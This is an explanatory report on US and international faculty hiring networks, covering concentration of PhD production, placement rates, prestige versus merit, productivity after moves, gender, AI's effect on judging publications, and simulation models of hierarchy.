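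A small difference in yearly attrition adds up. Suppose 80 of 100 new professors trained at large producers and 20 at small ones, and that 4 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second leave each year. After ten years, about 53 of the first group and 9 of the second remain. The large producers' share has risen from 80 to 86 percent without any further hiring.

The census does not show why people left. It makes no distinction between professors who failed to get tenure, retired, or took better-paid jobs in industry. Losing good researchers because of weak support would call for a different response from losing them to better offers.

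Professors with Canadian or British doctorates left at about the same rate as those with American ones, but those who trained in other countries left at higher rates overall, in every domain, and in 39 fields. The number of self-hires is high even though they left 1.2 times as often as other professors.

### Professors and their advisers

Most professors work at a university that trains fewer professors than the one where they studied. Wapman and colleagues estimate that the typical professor with an American doctorate will therefore train 2.4 times fewer future professors than their own adviser did.

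Suppose two universities each employ 50 professors. The first has trained 120 of the professors now working, or 2.4 per faculty member, and the second has trained 50, or one per faculty member. A graduate of the first who takes a job at the second can expect to train one future professor, compared with 2.4 for their adviser. The census lists universities rather than advisers, so the published figure is estimated from university averages like these, not counted from each adviser's students.

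In a closed system with a constant number of posts, professors must train one successor each on average, however unequal the system is, so the number trained does not fall from one generation to the next. Even without a prestige hierarchy, most people's advisers would have trained more professors than the average professor does, because a list of everyone's advisers includes someone who trained ten professors ten times and leaves out anyone who trained none.

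In *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition*, Lievers, Goggins and Arsenault (2026) traced individual advisers for mechanical engineering programs in Canada, identifying 1,076 advisers of 1,067 theses. Eleven advisers had at least five former students on the faculty of these programs, and 40 percent of the advisers accounted for about 60 percent of the professors. Professors were much less concentrated among advisers than among universities. However, the list omits advisers whose students all went elsewhere or left academia, so it understates the inequality among advisers.

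### Other countries and single fields

The studies below all find strong concentration, but they count different people and different institutions:

| Setting | Professors counted | Concentration | Placed upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all fields, 2011–2020 | 238,676 with American doctorates | 20.4% of universities trained 80% | 5–23%, by field |
| United States and Canada, computer science, 2011–2012 | 5,032 | 9% of departments trained half | 12% |
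| China, doctorates from 1990–2020 | 23,994 with Chinese doctorates | 22% of universities trained about 78% | 9.3% |
| Canada, mechanical engineering, 2024 | 1,096 with doctorates from any country | 22% of institutions trained 78% | 7% moved up a tier |

The Chinese figures come from Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding University Hierarchy and Prestige in China through Domestic Ph.D. Hiring Network*. They used ORCID, a register in which researchers record their own education and jobs, and found a Gini coefficient of 0.78. They write as though this coefficient meant that 22 percent of universities trained 78 percent of professors, but one cannot be derived from the other. If the top 22 percent of universities had each trained the same number of professors, and the rest had each trained the same smaller number, the split would be identical but the coefficient would be 0.56.

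Tian and colleagues also report that the coefficient rose from 0.63 for people who graduated in 1990–2000 to 0.73 and then 0.76 for graduates of the next two decades. In the United States, departures make older groups of professors look more concentrated, so the low figure for the oldest Chinese group is surprising. The rise is still uncertain because the coefficient for the whole period is higher than for any single decade, which could not happen if every calculation covered the same universities. The set of universities therefore probably changed over time, which may explain some of the increase.

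In Chinese computer science, 9.3 percent of placements are at a more prestigious university than the one where the graduate trained, a somewhat smaller share than in American computer science. However, the Chinese network includes only people with Chinese doctorates, and leading Chinese universities increasingly prefer candidates who trained abroad. Those candidates may have taken some of the jobs that domestic graduates could have moved up into.

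Lievers and colleagues found 235 institutions worldwide that had trained at least one of the Canadian mechanical engineering professors. Many foreign universities on that list had trained only one or two, so the list is long and its leading 22 percent includes more universities. The University of Toronto alone trained 104 of the 1,096 professors, or 9.5 percent. The top five American universities together trained 13.8 percent of all American professors, so the leading one's share must be well below Toronto's. One university can dominate more easily in a smaller country and within a single field.

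The table's 7 percent for upward movement in Canada counts only moves between tiers, so it would be higher if every university had its own rank. Lievers and colleagues sorted the 38 programs into four tiers by PageRank, with only Toronto and McGill in the highest. Of the 178 professors who trained in the third tier, 16 work in the second and none in the first. Toronto and McGill hired more than half of their professors from outside the 38 programs, mostly from abroad, so they are less closed than these counts suggest.

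Self-hiring also complicates international comparisons of upward placement. Wapman and colleagues cite self-hiring rates of 36 percent in Russia, 67 percent in South Africa and 73 percent in Portugal. If 73 percent of professors work at the university that trained them, at most 27 percent can have moved to a more prestigious one, regardless of how much prestige affects hiring.

A few universities also train many of the professors in small and scattered fields. Akbari and colleagues note that 10 percent of departments in American industrial engineering trained nearly half of the field's professors. They also cite a study of economists in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, who on average work at universities 22.6 ranks below the one that trained them. A newer or more specialized field can depend on universities that a general ranking would not put first. According to *Where are GIScience Faculty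 Hired from?*, Wuhan University trained 5.5 percent of the world's geographic information science professors and the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained 3.4 percent, each more than any American university.

### Production and placement rate

These figures are easy to misread as the odds that a graduate will become a professor. A university's production is the product of two numbers:

professors trained = doctorates granted × placement rate

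If one university places 20 of its 100 doctoral graduates as professors and another places 4 of 20, both have a placement rate of 20 percent, but the first trains five times as many professors. A hiring network includes only the 20 and the 4, so calculating the rates also requires a count of each university's doctoral graduates.

Mackie and Rockwell (2023), in *Beyond market share*, made this correction for American anthropology. They used federal education statistics to count the doctorates each program granted between 2000 and 2019, then looked for the graduates in a 2019–2020 directory of anthropology departments. Unlike the national census, their list of employers included colleges that grant only bachelor's degrees. Of the 10,705 graduates, 1,829 (17.1 percent) held tenure-track posts.

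Production was concentrated, with 20 universities accounting for half of the professors. But so were doctorates. The ten largest programs had granted 26.7 percent of them. Once Mackie and Rockwell divided by the number of graduates, the order changed considerably:

| Program | Share of all placements | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 4.9% | 28.5% |
| University of Michigan | 4.3% | 23.7% |
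| Harvard University | 3.7% | 27.2% |
| New York University | 2.9% | 28.8% |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | under 1.5% | 28.6% |
| University of Arkansas | under 1.5% | 25.8% |

Berkeley's anthropology program had the third-largest share of placements but was not among the twelve programs that placed the highest proportion of their graduates. In the quarter of programs with the largest shares, that proportion ranged from 12.8 to 28.8 percent. The median for all programs was 14.0 percent, so some of the programs with the largest shares placed a smaller proportion of their graduates than the typical program did.

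Chicago's lead comes more from the size of its program than from its placement rate, though both were above average. It granted 314 doctorates and placed roughly 90 of those graduates as professors, while the average program granted 100 and placed 17. Chicago therefore granted about three times as many doctorates and placed its graduates at 1.7 times the average rate, so it produced about five times as many professors as the average program.

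High rates at small programs are less certain. At least one of the twelve programs with the highest rates has only 0.2 percent of placements, or about four professors. One hire more or fewer would change such a program's rate by several percentage points, so the difference between San Antonio's 28.6 percent and Arkansas's 25.8 percent is too small to mean much to a prospective student.

Even an accurate placement rate understates the chance of success for someone who tries to become a professor, because some graduates never want such a job. Mackie and Rockwell lowered the rate further by including people who had finished their doctorates only months earlier and leaving out anthropologists in other departments. The rate also gives all posts equal weight, so a program whose graduates go to teaching colleges can have the same rate as one whose graduates go to leading research departments.

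The definition of the rate matters at least as much for a whole field. Three studies of American engineers give very different answers:

- Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, followed people who graduated between 2006 and 2015. Depending on the year, between 7.5 and 8.9 percent became professors in the United States within five years.
- Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, used yearly totals of graduates and professors instead of following individuals. They estimated an average chance of 12.4 percent for 2006 to 2021.
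- In *Mapping scientists’ career trajectories in the survey of doctorate recipients*, 20 percent of engineers held a tenure-track post seven to nine years after the doctorate.

The longer period probably explains part of the gap, since many people take other jobs first. The gap is similar in computing. Hong and colleagues found that 11.9 to 14.0 percent of graduates in mathematics and computing became professors within five years, while in the survey, 34 percent of computer and information scientists were on the tenure track after seven to nine years. The survey figure is based on only 348 people and excludes mathematicians, 52 percent of whom were on the tenure track.

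Production is the right measure of where a field's professors come from. A funder who pays for doctoral places and hopes that the students become professors needs the placement rate instead, preferably for the particular research group, because a single rate for the university hides differences among its graduates. Hong and colleagues found that students of early-career advisers had 27.5 percent higher odds of a faculty post than students of late-career advisers.

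## Separating ability from the advantage of a famous university

About a fifth of American universities trained most of the country's professors, and few graduates move up from the university that trained them. There are four common explanations for this, and several could be true at once:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Leading universities admit stronger students | Their graduates do better work wherever they end up, and would have done so with a doctorate from elsewhere |
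| They train students better | Their graduates do better work wherever they end up, but equally able students who trained elsewhere do not |
| They give researchers more resources | People do more while they are at a leading university than they would do elsewhere |
| They lend graduates a name | Graduates get better jobs than equally good candidates from elsewhere, and do no better work once hired |

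*Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy*, a study of archaeologists, explains that sociologists call a system universalistic if people succeed or fail on merit alone, and particularistic if other things about them also affect the outcome. A hiring network could come from either kind of system. An arrow from Harvard to Ohio State looks the same whether the committee read the candidate's papers closely or considered only the Harvard degree.

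### How small differences become large ones

Top universities could produce up to six times as many professors as lower-ranked ones even if committees hired on ability alone and the students differed only slightly on average. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows how this can happen. When jobs are scarce, committees hire only from the far end of the range of ability, where a small difference between two averages becomes a large difference in the number of candidates.

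Suppose that ability follows a bell curve at two universities, and that the average graduate of the stronger one is half a standard deviation better. Committees ignore the names and hire everyone above a fixed bar:

| Hired from the weaker university | Hired from the stronger university | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. Only the bar has risen.

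How much of the real gap ability could explain depends on how selective hiring is. In Mackie and Rockwell's data, about 17 percent of anthropology graduates held tenure-track posts, which is close to the rate in the first row, where the ratio is only about two. For merit alone to place 30 percent of one university's graduates and 5 percent of another's, their average ability would have to differ by a large amount, about 1.1 standard deviations. But posts at leading departments are much scarcer than posts in general, and some of the sixfold gap comes from larger doctoral programs. The model shows that a fair market could produce very unequal results, but it doesn't show that the actual market is fair.

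### Predicting first appointments

Another approach is to ask which facts about candidates predict the jobs they get. Way and colleagues did this in 2016 for 2,659 computer scientists who became assistant professors between 1970 and 2011. Their model replays the job market one year at a time:

1. It splits the year's hires into a list of candidates and a list of jobs.
2. It fills the jobs one by one. The chance that a department ranked *r* goes next is proportional to 1/*r*, so the top departments usually choose early.
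3. The department picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with the odds weighted by 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*·*x*)). Here *x* lists the features of the candidate and the job, *w* holds the importance of each feature, and *w*·*x* is the weighted total.
4. The program compares the rank of each person's simulated employer with that of the real one, and adjusts *w* to make the errors smaller.

Way and colleagues added the features in order of how much each improved the predictions. The difference in rank between the doctoral and the hiring department came first. The candidate's number of papers, adjusted for subfield, came second, and the rank of the hiring department third. Postdoctoral experience and geographic region improved the predictions slightly, and only in combination. Postdocs seem to help mainly by giving people more time to publish.

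A candidate's pedigree predicted their job better than their paper count did, but three problems weaken this as evidence that a university's name helps its graduates get hired. The ranking came from the same hires the model was used to predict, so some of its success is built in. A paper count also doesn't measure quality. If a committee correctly judged that a Stanford graduate's four papers were better than someone else's seven, the choice would look like an effect of prestige in the model. And everyone in the data had found a job, so we can't use the model to learn about the people whom committees turned down.

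The model also underestimated how often departments hire their own graduates (2.0 percent of simulated hires, against 6.6 percent of real ones) and how often pairs of departments hire from each other. Way and colleagues suspect that existing personal and professional connections explain the difference.

Headworth and Freese, whose data on sociologists include people who did not get jobs, found an "enormous relationship" between a person's doctoral institution and whether they got a research-oriented tenure-track post. But doctoral institution was about as strongly related to how much students had published and which awards they had won as it was to getting a post. Candidates from leading programs therefore tended to have better records when they applied, and a committee that never saw the university's name might still have preferred them.

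This counts against the simplest version of the idea that sociology is a caste system. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a short commentary on the paper, argues that Headworth and Freese misread their own results, and that cautious committees relying on "objective" achievements, and to some degree on signals, will still produce something that looks a lot like a caste system. The objection has some force, because a student's publications also depend on the adviser and on how much paid research time the program provides.

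### Co-authors as a clue

In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) set a harder test than that of the 2016 model by predicting the jobs of people outside the training data. They trained several kinds of model on computer scientists hired between 2010 and 2017, then predicted which of those hired between 2018 and 2020 had started at a top-ten department. They took their ranks from CSRankings, which is based on publications, to avoid predicting hires with a ranking made from hires.

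A doctorate from a top-ten department was a useful but crude predictor of where a new professor would start. Of the new professors with such a doctorate, 36 percent started at a top-ten department, and they made up 67 percent of all new professors who started at one.

Dies and colleagues scored the models on how well they picked out the top-ten hires without false alarms. A perfect model would score 1:

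| Information the model used | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.222 |
| Co-authorship network | 0.334 |
| Rank of doctoral department | 0.345 |
| Publication record | 0.406 |
| Rank and publication record | 0.424 |
| All three | 0.458 |

Here the publication record is a better predictor than pedigree, which seems to reverse the 2016 result. But six of the record's eleven measures concern papers written with professors, including professors at top-ten and top-fifty departments. A student at MIT has far more opportunities to write such papers than a student at a small program, so these measures partly reflect pedigree. Also, when Dies and colleagues widened the target from the top ten departments to the top twenty or more, the doctoral department's rank became the better predictor.

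Adding the co-authorship network improved scores by 7 to 10 percent on average, with the clearest gains for top-ten jobs. Dies and colleagues suggest that co-authors are a proxy for the people who write a candidate's recommendation letters. It is still unclear whether the letters help because a famous co-author has seen the candidate's ability at first hand or just because committees recognize the co-author's name.

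Even the best model made many mistakes. These datasets all lack much of what decides a search, such as the text of the letters or the subfield the department wants.

### Comparing training with the workplace

Professors' careers after hiring offer a different kind of evidence. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,453 computer scientists in their first five years as professors. The job market regularly separates people who trained at similar places and brings together people who trained at different ones, which allowed two comparisons between pairs matched on age, gender, subfield and postdoctoral training. The first paired people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at places of different prestige. The second paired people with similar training and similar records before they were hired,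 one of whom had landed a more prestigious job.

| What differed | Papers in the first five years | Citations in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of training | No significant difference | 301 more for the person with more prestigious training |
| Prestige of workplace | 5.1 more for the person with the more prestigious job | 344 more for the person with the more prestigious job |

The results varied a lot from pair to pair. The person with the more prestigious job published more in only 57 percent of the pairs. The median advantage in citations was 112, much less than the average of 344.

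Way and colleagues then considered four ways in which prestigious departments could come to have more productive professors. Three of them did poorly:

- Departments might select people who are already productive. But a job ten places higher in the ranking went with only 0.28 more papers in the five years before hiring. From the middle of the top fifth of departments to the middle of the bottom fifth, that adds up to 4 or 5 papers, while the gap after hiring was 17. (Some of the growth may only reflect that people publish more once they are professors.)
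- Departments might push people to meet a local standard. But only 39 percent of new professors ended up closer to their department's typical output than to their own earlier output.
- Departments might get rid of unproductive people. But professors left at similar rates at every level of prestige, and their output was a weak predictor of whether they stayed.

That left the working environment itself. Professors published more in larger departments and in departments with more doctoral students per professor.

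The matched pairs don't quite show that doctoral training at a famous university makes no difference to later output. Suppose a mid-ranked department hires two new professors, one from Princeton and one from a little-known program. The second had to overcome their program's unfamiliar name, so they may be unusually good among its graduates. If so, the comparison hides any benefit of training at Princeton.

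The same result also bears on whether hiring committees overrate famous universities. If they did, and hired weaker candidates as a result, Princeton graduates should publish less on average than colleagues in the same department with less prestigious degrees. Way and colleagues found no sign of this. Equal output is what we would expect if committees judged candidates accurately, but also if the workplace determined nearly all of a researcher's output. The result also doesn't rule out hidden differences between people who got better jobs and those who did not, since committees may have seen promise that a publication list doesn't show.

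A related study of computer scientists, *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), found that graduates of elite departments started their careers with higher output. Researchers' later productivity was associated with where they worked, but not with where they had trained.

Citations follow a different pattern from papers, since both training and workplace were associated with more of them. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined the first 15 years of careers in six scientific and technical fields. Before adjusting for who worked with whom, researchers at elite institutions averaged 21.8 papers and 494 citations each, compared with 20.1 papers and 305 citations for the others. We can't tell from citation counts whether elite researchers write better papers or get more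 attention from readers.

*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) also finds that the workplace matters. Professors who trained abroad publish more papers that rank in the most-cited 1 percent than their American-trained colleagues do. This lead almost disappears when the comparison is limited to professors of the same rank in the same field at the same university, but about four-fifths of their lead in total papers remains.

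### Funded students and postdocs

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) argue that the workplace raises output mostly through the people it provides. They combined records of 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines with federal counts of postdocs and of graduate students funded to do research instead of teaching. They also separated the papers each professor wrote with members of their research group from the rest.

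Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the twelve disciplines where they usually publish with a group, and 1.05 in the other thirteen. The difference came from papers written with group members, since professors wrote nearly the same number without them (0.74 and 0.78 a year).

Research groups are larger at prestigious universities. In disciplines where researchers work in groups, the top tenth of the hierarchy had 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the bottom tenth. The ratio was 1.4 in psychology and 8.2 in biology. The junior researchers published at almost the same rate everywhere, and each tenth up the hierarchy added less than 0.01 papers a year. If leading universities had much more productive students, this difference should have been larger. However, this comparison is based on the number of papers, not their quality.

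Zhang and colleagues also followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. They matched professors who moved somewhere with more funded labor to similar professors who moved somewhere with less. Three to four years later, those who had moved to places with more funded labor averaged 0.9 (± 0.4) more group members than their matches.

There are two reasons to think labor is only part of the explanation. First, Zhang and colleagues count people as group members only if they have published with the professor, so a productive group will tend to look large. Second, in their figures, each step of a tenth up the hierarchy was associated with 0.06 more group papers a year, but also with 0.04 more papers written without the group. By that measure, about two-fifths of the rise in output with prestige is in papers that extra students and postdocs did not co-write. Lighter teaching, better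 colleagues or ability could explain those papers.

A university with four times as many funded researchers per professor sends more candidates into every faculty search, and their publication lists benefit from the work of well-staffed groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why elite universities train so many professors.

### What happens when professors move

If a better workplace raises output, professors who move to one should start to publish more. Yan and Ni tested this in May 2026 with 11,535 professors who changed American universities between 2011 and 2020 and about 208,000 who stayed. Their ranking of universities by moves correlates with the hiring ranking at 0.75, and 74 percent of the universities in its top tenth are also in the top tenth of the hiring ranking.

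Comparing each professor's output before and after a move would be misleading, because people often move while their careers are taking off. Yan and Ni therefore fitted a straight line to each professor's output in the years before the move, extended it past the move, and measured how far actual output departed from it. On average, output stayed within about 5 percent of the line, and people who moved to more prestigious universities showed no lasting gain. Citation impact was about 11 percent below its predicted level four years after the move.

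A straight line may be a demanding standard, because someone who has just had three very good years is likely to slow down wherever they work. A real benefit from the new university could then look like no change. Yan and Ni also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the line. They matched each of 6,837 movers with three professors who had stayed and who had the same department and rank, a doctorate from about the same year and similar earlier output. The difference in output growth was again almost zero. But this comparison pools moves in every direction, so gains from moving up could cancel losses from moving down.

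After researchers moved, the share of their co-authors who were new rose by about two percentage points. Full professors published 4 to 5 percent less, but the citation impact of their work was 25 to 35 percent higher after five years. Output rose slightly in engineering and medicine, and somewhat more in the applied sciences.

Yan and Ni conclude that prestigious universities mostly attract people who are already productive. They report that 35 percent of moves went up a tier and 20 percent went down. Other researchers find much less net upward movement. Kavaraganahalli Prasanna (2025), in *Quantifying patterns in faculty mid-career moves in PhD granting universities*, counted 20,507 moves over the same decade and found that 52 percent went up and 48 percent went down. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty*, also found that professors are equally likely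 to move up or down, and that their salaries rise in both cases.

The choice of ranking probably explains much of this disagreement. Yan and Ni ranked universities by the moves themselves, so a university that gains many professors rises in the ranking, and moves to it then look upward. Kavaraganahalli Prasanna used a ranking based on hiring. His result makes it doubtful that mid-career moves concentrate professors at the top as strongly as Yan and Ni suggest, but it doesn't affect their finding that output hardly changes.

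### Reconciling the studies of 2019 and 2026

Way and colleagues found in 2019 that a more prestigious workplace led to more papers, while Yan and Ni found that moving to one did not. The most obvious difference between the studies is career stage. A new assistant professor has no group, no grants and few collaborators outside their old laboratory, so the first employer influences all of these. Someone who moves ten years later brings an established research program and often their collaborators. Yan and Ni say that institutions may matter most in the formative years.

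But career stage can't be the full explanation, because assistant professors who moved showed no lasting gain in Yan and Ni's data either. Perhaps the first two or three years in a job matter most. Some of the 5.1 extra papers in the 2019 study may also have come from differences between people that the matching missed. When Yan and Ni compared people with their own past, which removes any fixed difference in talent, the effect of the workplace largely disappeared.

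The studies also measure different things. The 2019 pairs were all computer scientists, for whom groups matter a lot, while Yan and Ni averaged over every field. Yan and Ni also sorted moves by prestige, whereas Zhang and colleagues sorted them by funded labor. An increase of one group member may be too small to show up in an average over thousands of moves, many of which brought no extra students.

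The evidence is strongest that resources matter early in a career, at least in fields where professors lead research groups. It is weaker for any boost to established professors. None of these studies cleanly tests the value of the university's name itself. That would require something like sending real hiring committees applications that are identical except for the doctoral university.

### Gender

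Women made up 16 percent of the computer scientists in the 2016 hiring model. Adding gender did not significantly improve the model's predictions, but gender still had a nonzero weight. Way and colleagues calculated that a woman needed about one more paper than an otherwise equal man, roughly 10 percent more, to get the same job. In their model, the ten highest-ranked departments also appeared to hire more women than expected and the next ten fewer, possibly because the top departments had already recruited them.

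Differences in publication records can reflect unequal opportunity. Among those hired after 2002, men had published more than women by the time they started. Li and colleagues found that differences in co-authorship networks largely explain the gender gap in output among mid-career researchers. If women have less access to productive collaborators, a committee that rewards only publications will pass that disadvantage on, even if it doesn't consider gender.

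Men and women differ little in their later moves. Women changed universities slightly more often than men, but Kavaraganahalli Prasanna found that this was because the women were younger on average. Yan and Ni found no significant difference between men and women in how a move affected their research.

### When AI helps write the papers

All of these studies use publications to measure researchers' ability, and so do hiring committees. That measure is becoming less reliable. In *How Will We Judge* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers in theoretical computer science, so there will be more papers, and it is harder to know what the author contributed. Papers in his field list authors alphabetically, which already hid who did what. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but he expects them to word such statements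 carefully once their jobs depend on it. Recommendation letters might help, but many of them now seem to be AI-generated too.

A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 or later, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. Some European institutions already do something similar. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

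Graduates of less famous universities could be at a disadvantage if hiring committees stop trusting publications. Committees might then rely on the name of an applicant's university, because it is one of the few things on an application that AI can't improve. Changes at publication venues could have a similar effect. STOC, a leading theory conference, has ended anonymous submission for 2027 so that named people take responsibility for each paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). Reviewers will therefore see who wrote a paper and can easily find out where those people work.

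The effect could also go the other way. An unknown candidate would have a better chance with a committee that read three papers closely and asked questions at a blackboard for an hour than with one that looked quickly at a long list. Fortnow notes that AI could read applications more thoroughly than committees do, especially applications from universities the committee knows less about. *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship outside academia, found that AI helped experts from non-English-speaking countries more than it helped non-experts, which made the experts easier to tell apart from the non-experts.

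Nobody has yet measured whether committees rely more on pedigree than they did before. It will be hard to tell from the next few years of hiring data alone, because universities' finances are also changing the job market. According to Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), most hiring in theoretical computer science is now at universities with large endowments and at state flagships, while many others have cut back or frozen their searches. A candidate may even find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a mid-tier one.

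## Judging whether the ranking can change

A university that has placed many professors has more contacts in other departments and a better-known name, and both may help it place more. A hierarchy could then persist even if no university trained people better than any other. Few records follow a whole field through several generations of professors, so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

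### Simulating retirement and replacement

Lee and colleagues began with the real number of universities and posts in business, computer science and history. They then repeated three steps millions of times:

1. A professor chosen at random retires, which leaves a vacancy.
2. The department fills the vacancy by a lottery among all universities, and hires a graduate of the winner. The odds depend on past placements.
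3. The new professor counts as a placement for that university, which changes the odds in later lotteries.

They tried five rules for setting the odds. The ten-professor network can illustrate how the rules differ. If one of B's four professors, all of whom trained at A, retires, A is left with six placements, B with three and C with none. For the rules that use rank, A counts as 3, B as 2 and C as 1.

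| Rule | What sets a university's odds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty production | Its graduates employed anywhere | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Local homophily | Its graduates already in this department | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ranking | Its rank | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Rank-weighted production | Graduates anywhere × rank | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Rank-weighted homophily | Graduates in this department × rank | 100% | 0% | 0% |

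Two parameters change these odds. The first, *β*, is the strength of preference. The program raises each university's weight to the power *β*, and the table uses *β* = 1. At *β* = 0 every university has the same chance, and at *β* = 2 the faculty production rule would give A an 80 percent chance instead of 67 percent. The second parameter, *p*, is the share of vacancies that departments fill at random, ignoring the rule. Random hires matter most to universities like C, because under the faculty production rule C can get its first placement only through a random hire.

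Lee and colleagues simulated each rule from two starting points. In the equal start, the program assigned every professor's doctorate at random, so all universities had placed similar numbers of graduates. In the unequal start, each university had its real number of placements, but the program shuffled where those graduates worked. They ran each simulation until the share of upward placements settled, then compared that share and the Gini coefficient with the real values.

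### Which rules fit

No simulation with more than half of its hires at random resembled the real networks. With *β* = 1, these shares of random hires gave the best fit in business, computer science and history, in that order:

| Rule | Equal start | Unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty production | 0.7%, 2.0%, 0.9% | 0.8%, 2.0%, 0.9% |
| Local homophily | No fit | 0.7%, 1.9%, 0.7% |
| Ranking | No fit | No fit |
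| Rank-weighted production | 24.7%, 22.6%, 16.1% | 24.4%, 22.8%, 16.1% |
| Rank-weighted homophily | 23.6%, 18.8%, 13.4% | 23.8%, 18.7%, 13.4% |

Three of the five rules produced a realistic hierarchy among universities that began as equals. Local homophily didn't, at any strength tested, probably because each department kept hiring from the universities it happened to start with. These differed between departments, so no university could dominate the field. When the universities started out unequal, the same large producers were already present in most departments, and local homophily kept them there.

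The ranking rule fitted in only one of the combinations tested, business with an unequal start and *β* = 2, probably because ranks are too evenly spaced. If 100 universities have weights from 1 to 100, the top one is only twice as likely to win a lottery as the one in the middle. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.33, far below the 0.58 to 0.68 found in engineering fields.

The data do not determine how strongly departments prefer successful universities. The model also fits faculty production at *β* = 2, but only if departments fill 30 to 42 percent of vacancies at random. A field where nearly all departments moderately follow past placements looks much like one where most follow them closely and the rest ignore them.

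At *β* = 1, the faculty production rule does not make leading universities pull further ahead on average. If a university trained a tenth of the professors, its graduates make up about a tenth of those who retire and fill about a tenth of the vacancies. Inequality arises because lucky streaks accumulate and random hires undo them only slowly. If 2 percent of hires are random, the rate that fits computer science, a university with 100 more placements than average would see that lead shrink by about two, on average, each time the field replaced its whole faculty.

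Luck takes a long time to accumulate. Lee and colleagues ran the simulations in which few hires were random for 800*N*² steps, where *N* is the number of universities. In computer science, that is enough hires to replace the faculty more than 6,600 times. The simulations that started with equal universities therefore show where a field would eventually end up under these rules, but they aren't evidence that a new field would develop a steep hierarchy within a few decades.

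Another weakness of faculty production is that every department, whatever its own rank, draws hires with the same probabilities from each university. This is also true of the rewired networks in Wapman and colleagues' null model, whose hierarchies were less steep than the real ones in most fields. The rule should therefore produce hierarchies that are not steep enough. It could still pass the test because the tolerance was wide. Lee and colleagues added the squared errors in the Gini coefficient and the share of upward placements, and accepted any total up to 0.1, so a network with the right Gini coefficient could pass with 40 percent upward placements instead of 10.

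### Global and local reputation

Lee and colleagues then compared network features they had not used to fit the models. One was harmonic centrality, which is high if a university can reach most others in few steps along the hiring arrows. It averaged 0.38 in the real history network, 0.38 under the faculty production rule and 0.12 under local homophily. Faculty production did better overall on such measures, although no rule matched all of them in all three fields.

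Local homophily did better on visibility, which concerns whose graduates the members of a department see among their colleagues. If the top tenth of universities trained 40 percent of a department's professors, that group is overrepresented there by (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.1, or 3. In the real networks, this overrepresentation grows with the rank of the employer. Lee and colleagues calculated how closely each rule reproduced the pattern for graduates of the top tenth:

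| Field | Local homophily | Faculty production |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Computer science | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| History | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The figures are correlations with the real pattern. Faculty production does badly here because, under it, departments at the top and bottom hire from the same pool with the same odds, which should also make the hierarchy too shallow.

Lee and colleagues concluded that real hiring probably mixes the two rules. Smith and Lynn presented a model that does this in *Global and local preferential attachment in faculty hiring*, a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society. One parameter sets how much a university's total placements help it place more graduates anywhere, and the other sets how much its past placements at a particular employer help it place more there. With these two parameters, the model predicts both how total placements vary among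 universities and how the number of hires varies among pairs of universities, which is good support for a mixture. But this doesn't establish that past placements cause later ones, since a university with consistently strong graduates would also keep placing them in the same departments.

### When departments forget old hires

In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, a placement counts in full until the professor retires. Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics*, let its influence fade instead. Each hire is an endorsement of the doctoral university, and its weight shrinks by a fixed proportion every year. A university's score depends on the endorsements that others still remember. The attraction of hiring from it is:

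*u* = *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*d*²

Here *s* is the doctoral university's score and *d* is the difference between its score and the employer's. The chance of a hire is proportional to *e*ᵘ. A positive *b*₁ means departments prefer universities with high scores, and a negative *b*₂ means they prefer universities with scores close to their own. Universities have no inherent quality in this model, so any hierarchy comes from the endorsements alone.

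Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that equality is stable only while *b*₁ stays below a critical value. Below that value, random differences fade, but above it a small lead attracts more endorsements and grows into a lasting hierarchy. The preference for nearby universities affects the shape of that hierarchy but not the critical value. When the score is the square root of the remembered placements, the critical value is 2√(*n*/*m*), for *n* universities that make *m* hires a year.

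Kawakatsu and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics, using the 70 American universities that placed the most graduates between 1960 and 2000. A placement counted if the graduate later supervised a doctoral student at one of these universities. Simple placement counts predicted hires better than SpringRank or PageRank. A hire's direct influence halved about every five years, but its indirect influence lasted longer, through the later hires it encouraged. Most endorsements went to departments a few places higher in the hierarchy rather than to those at the top. They suggest that low-ranked departments may be unable to attract the few graduates of the leading ones.

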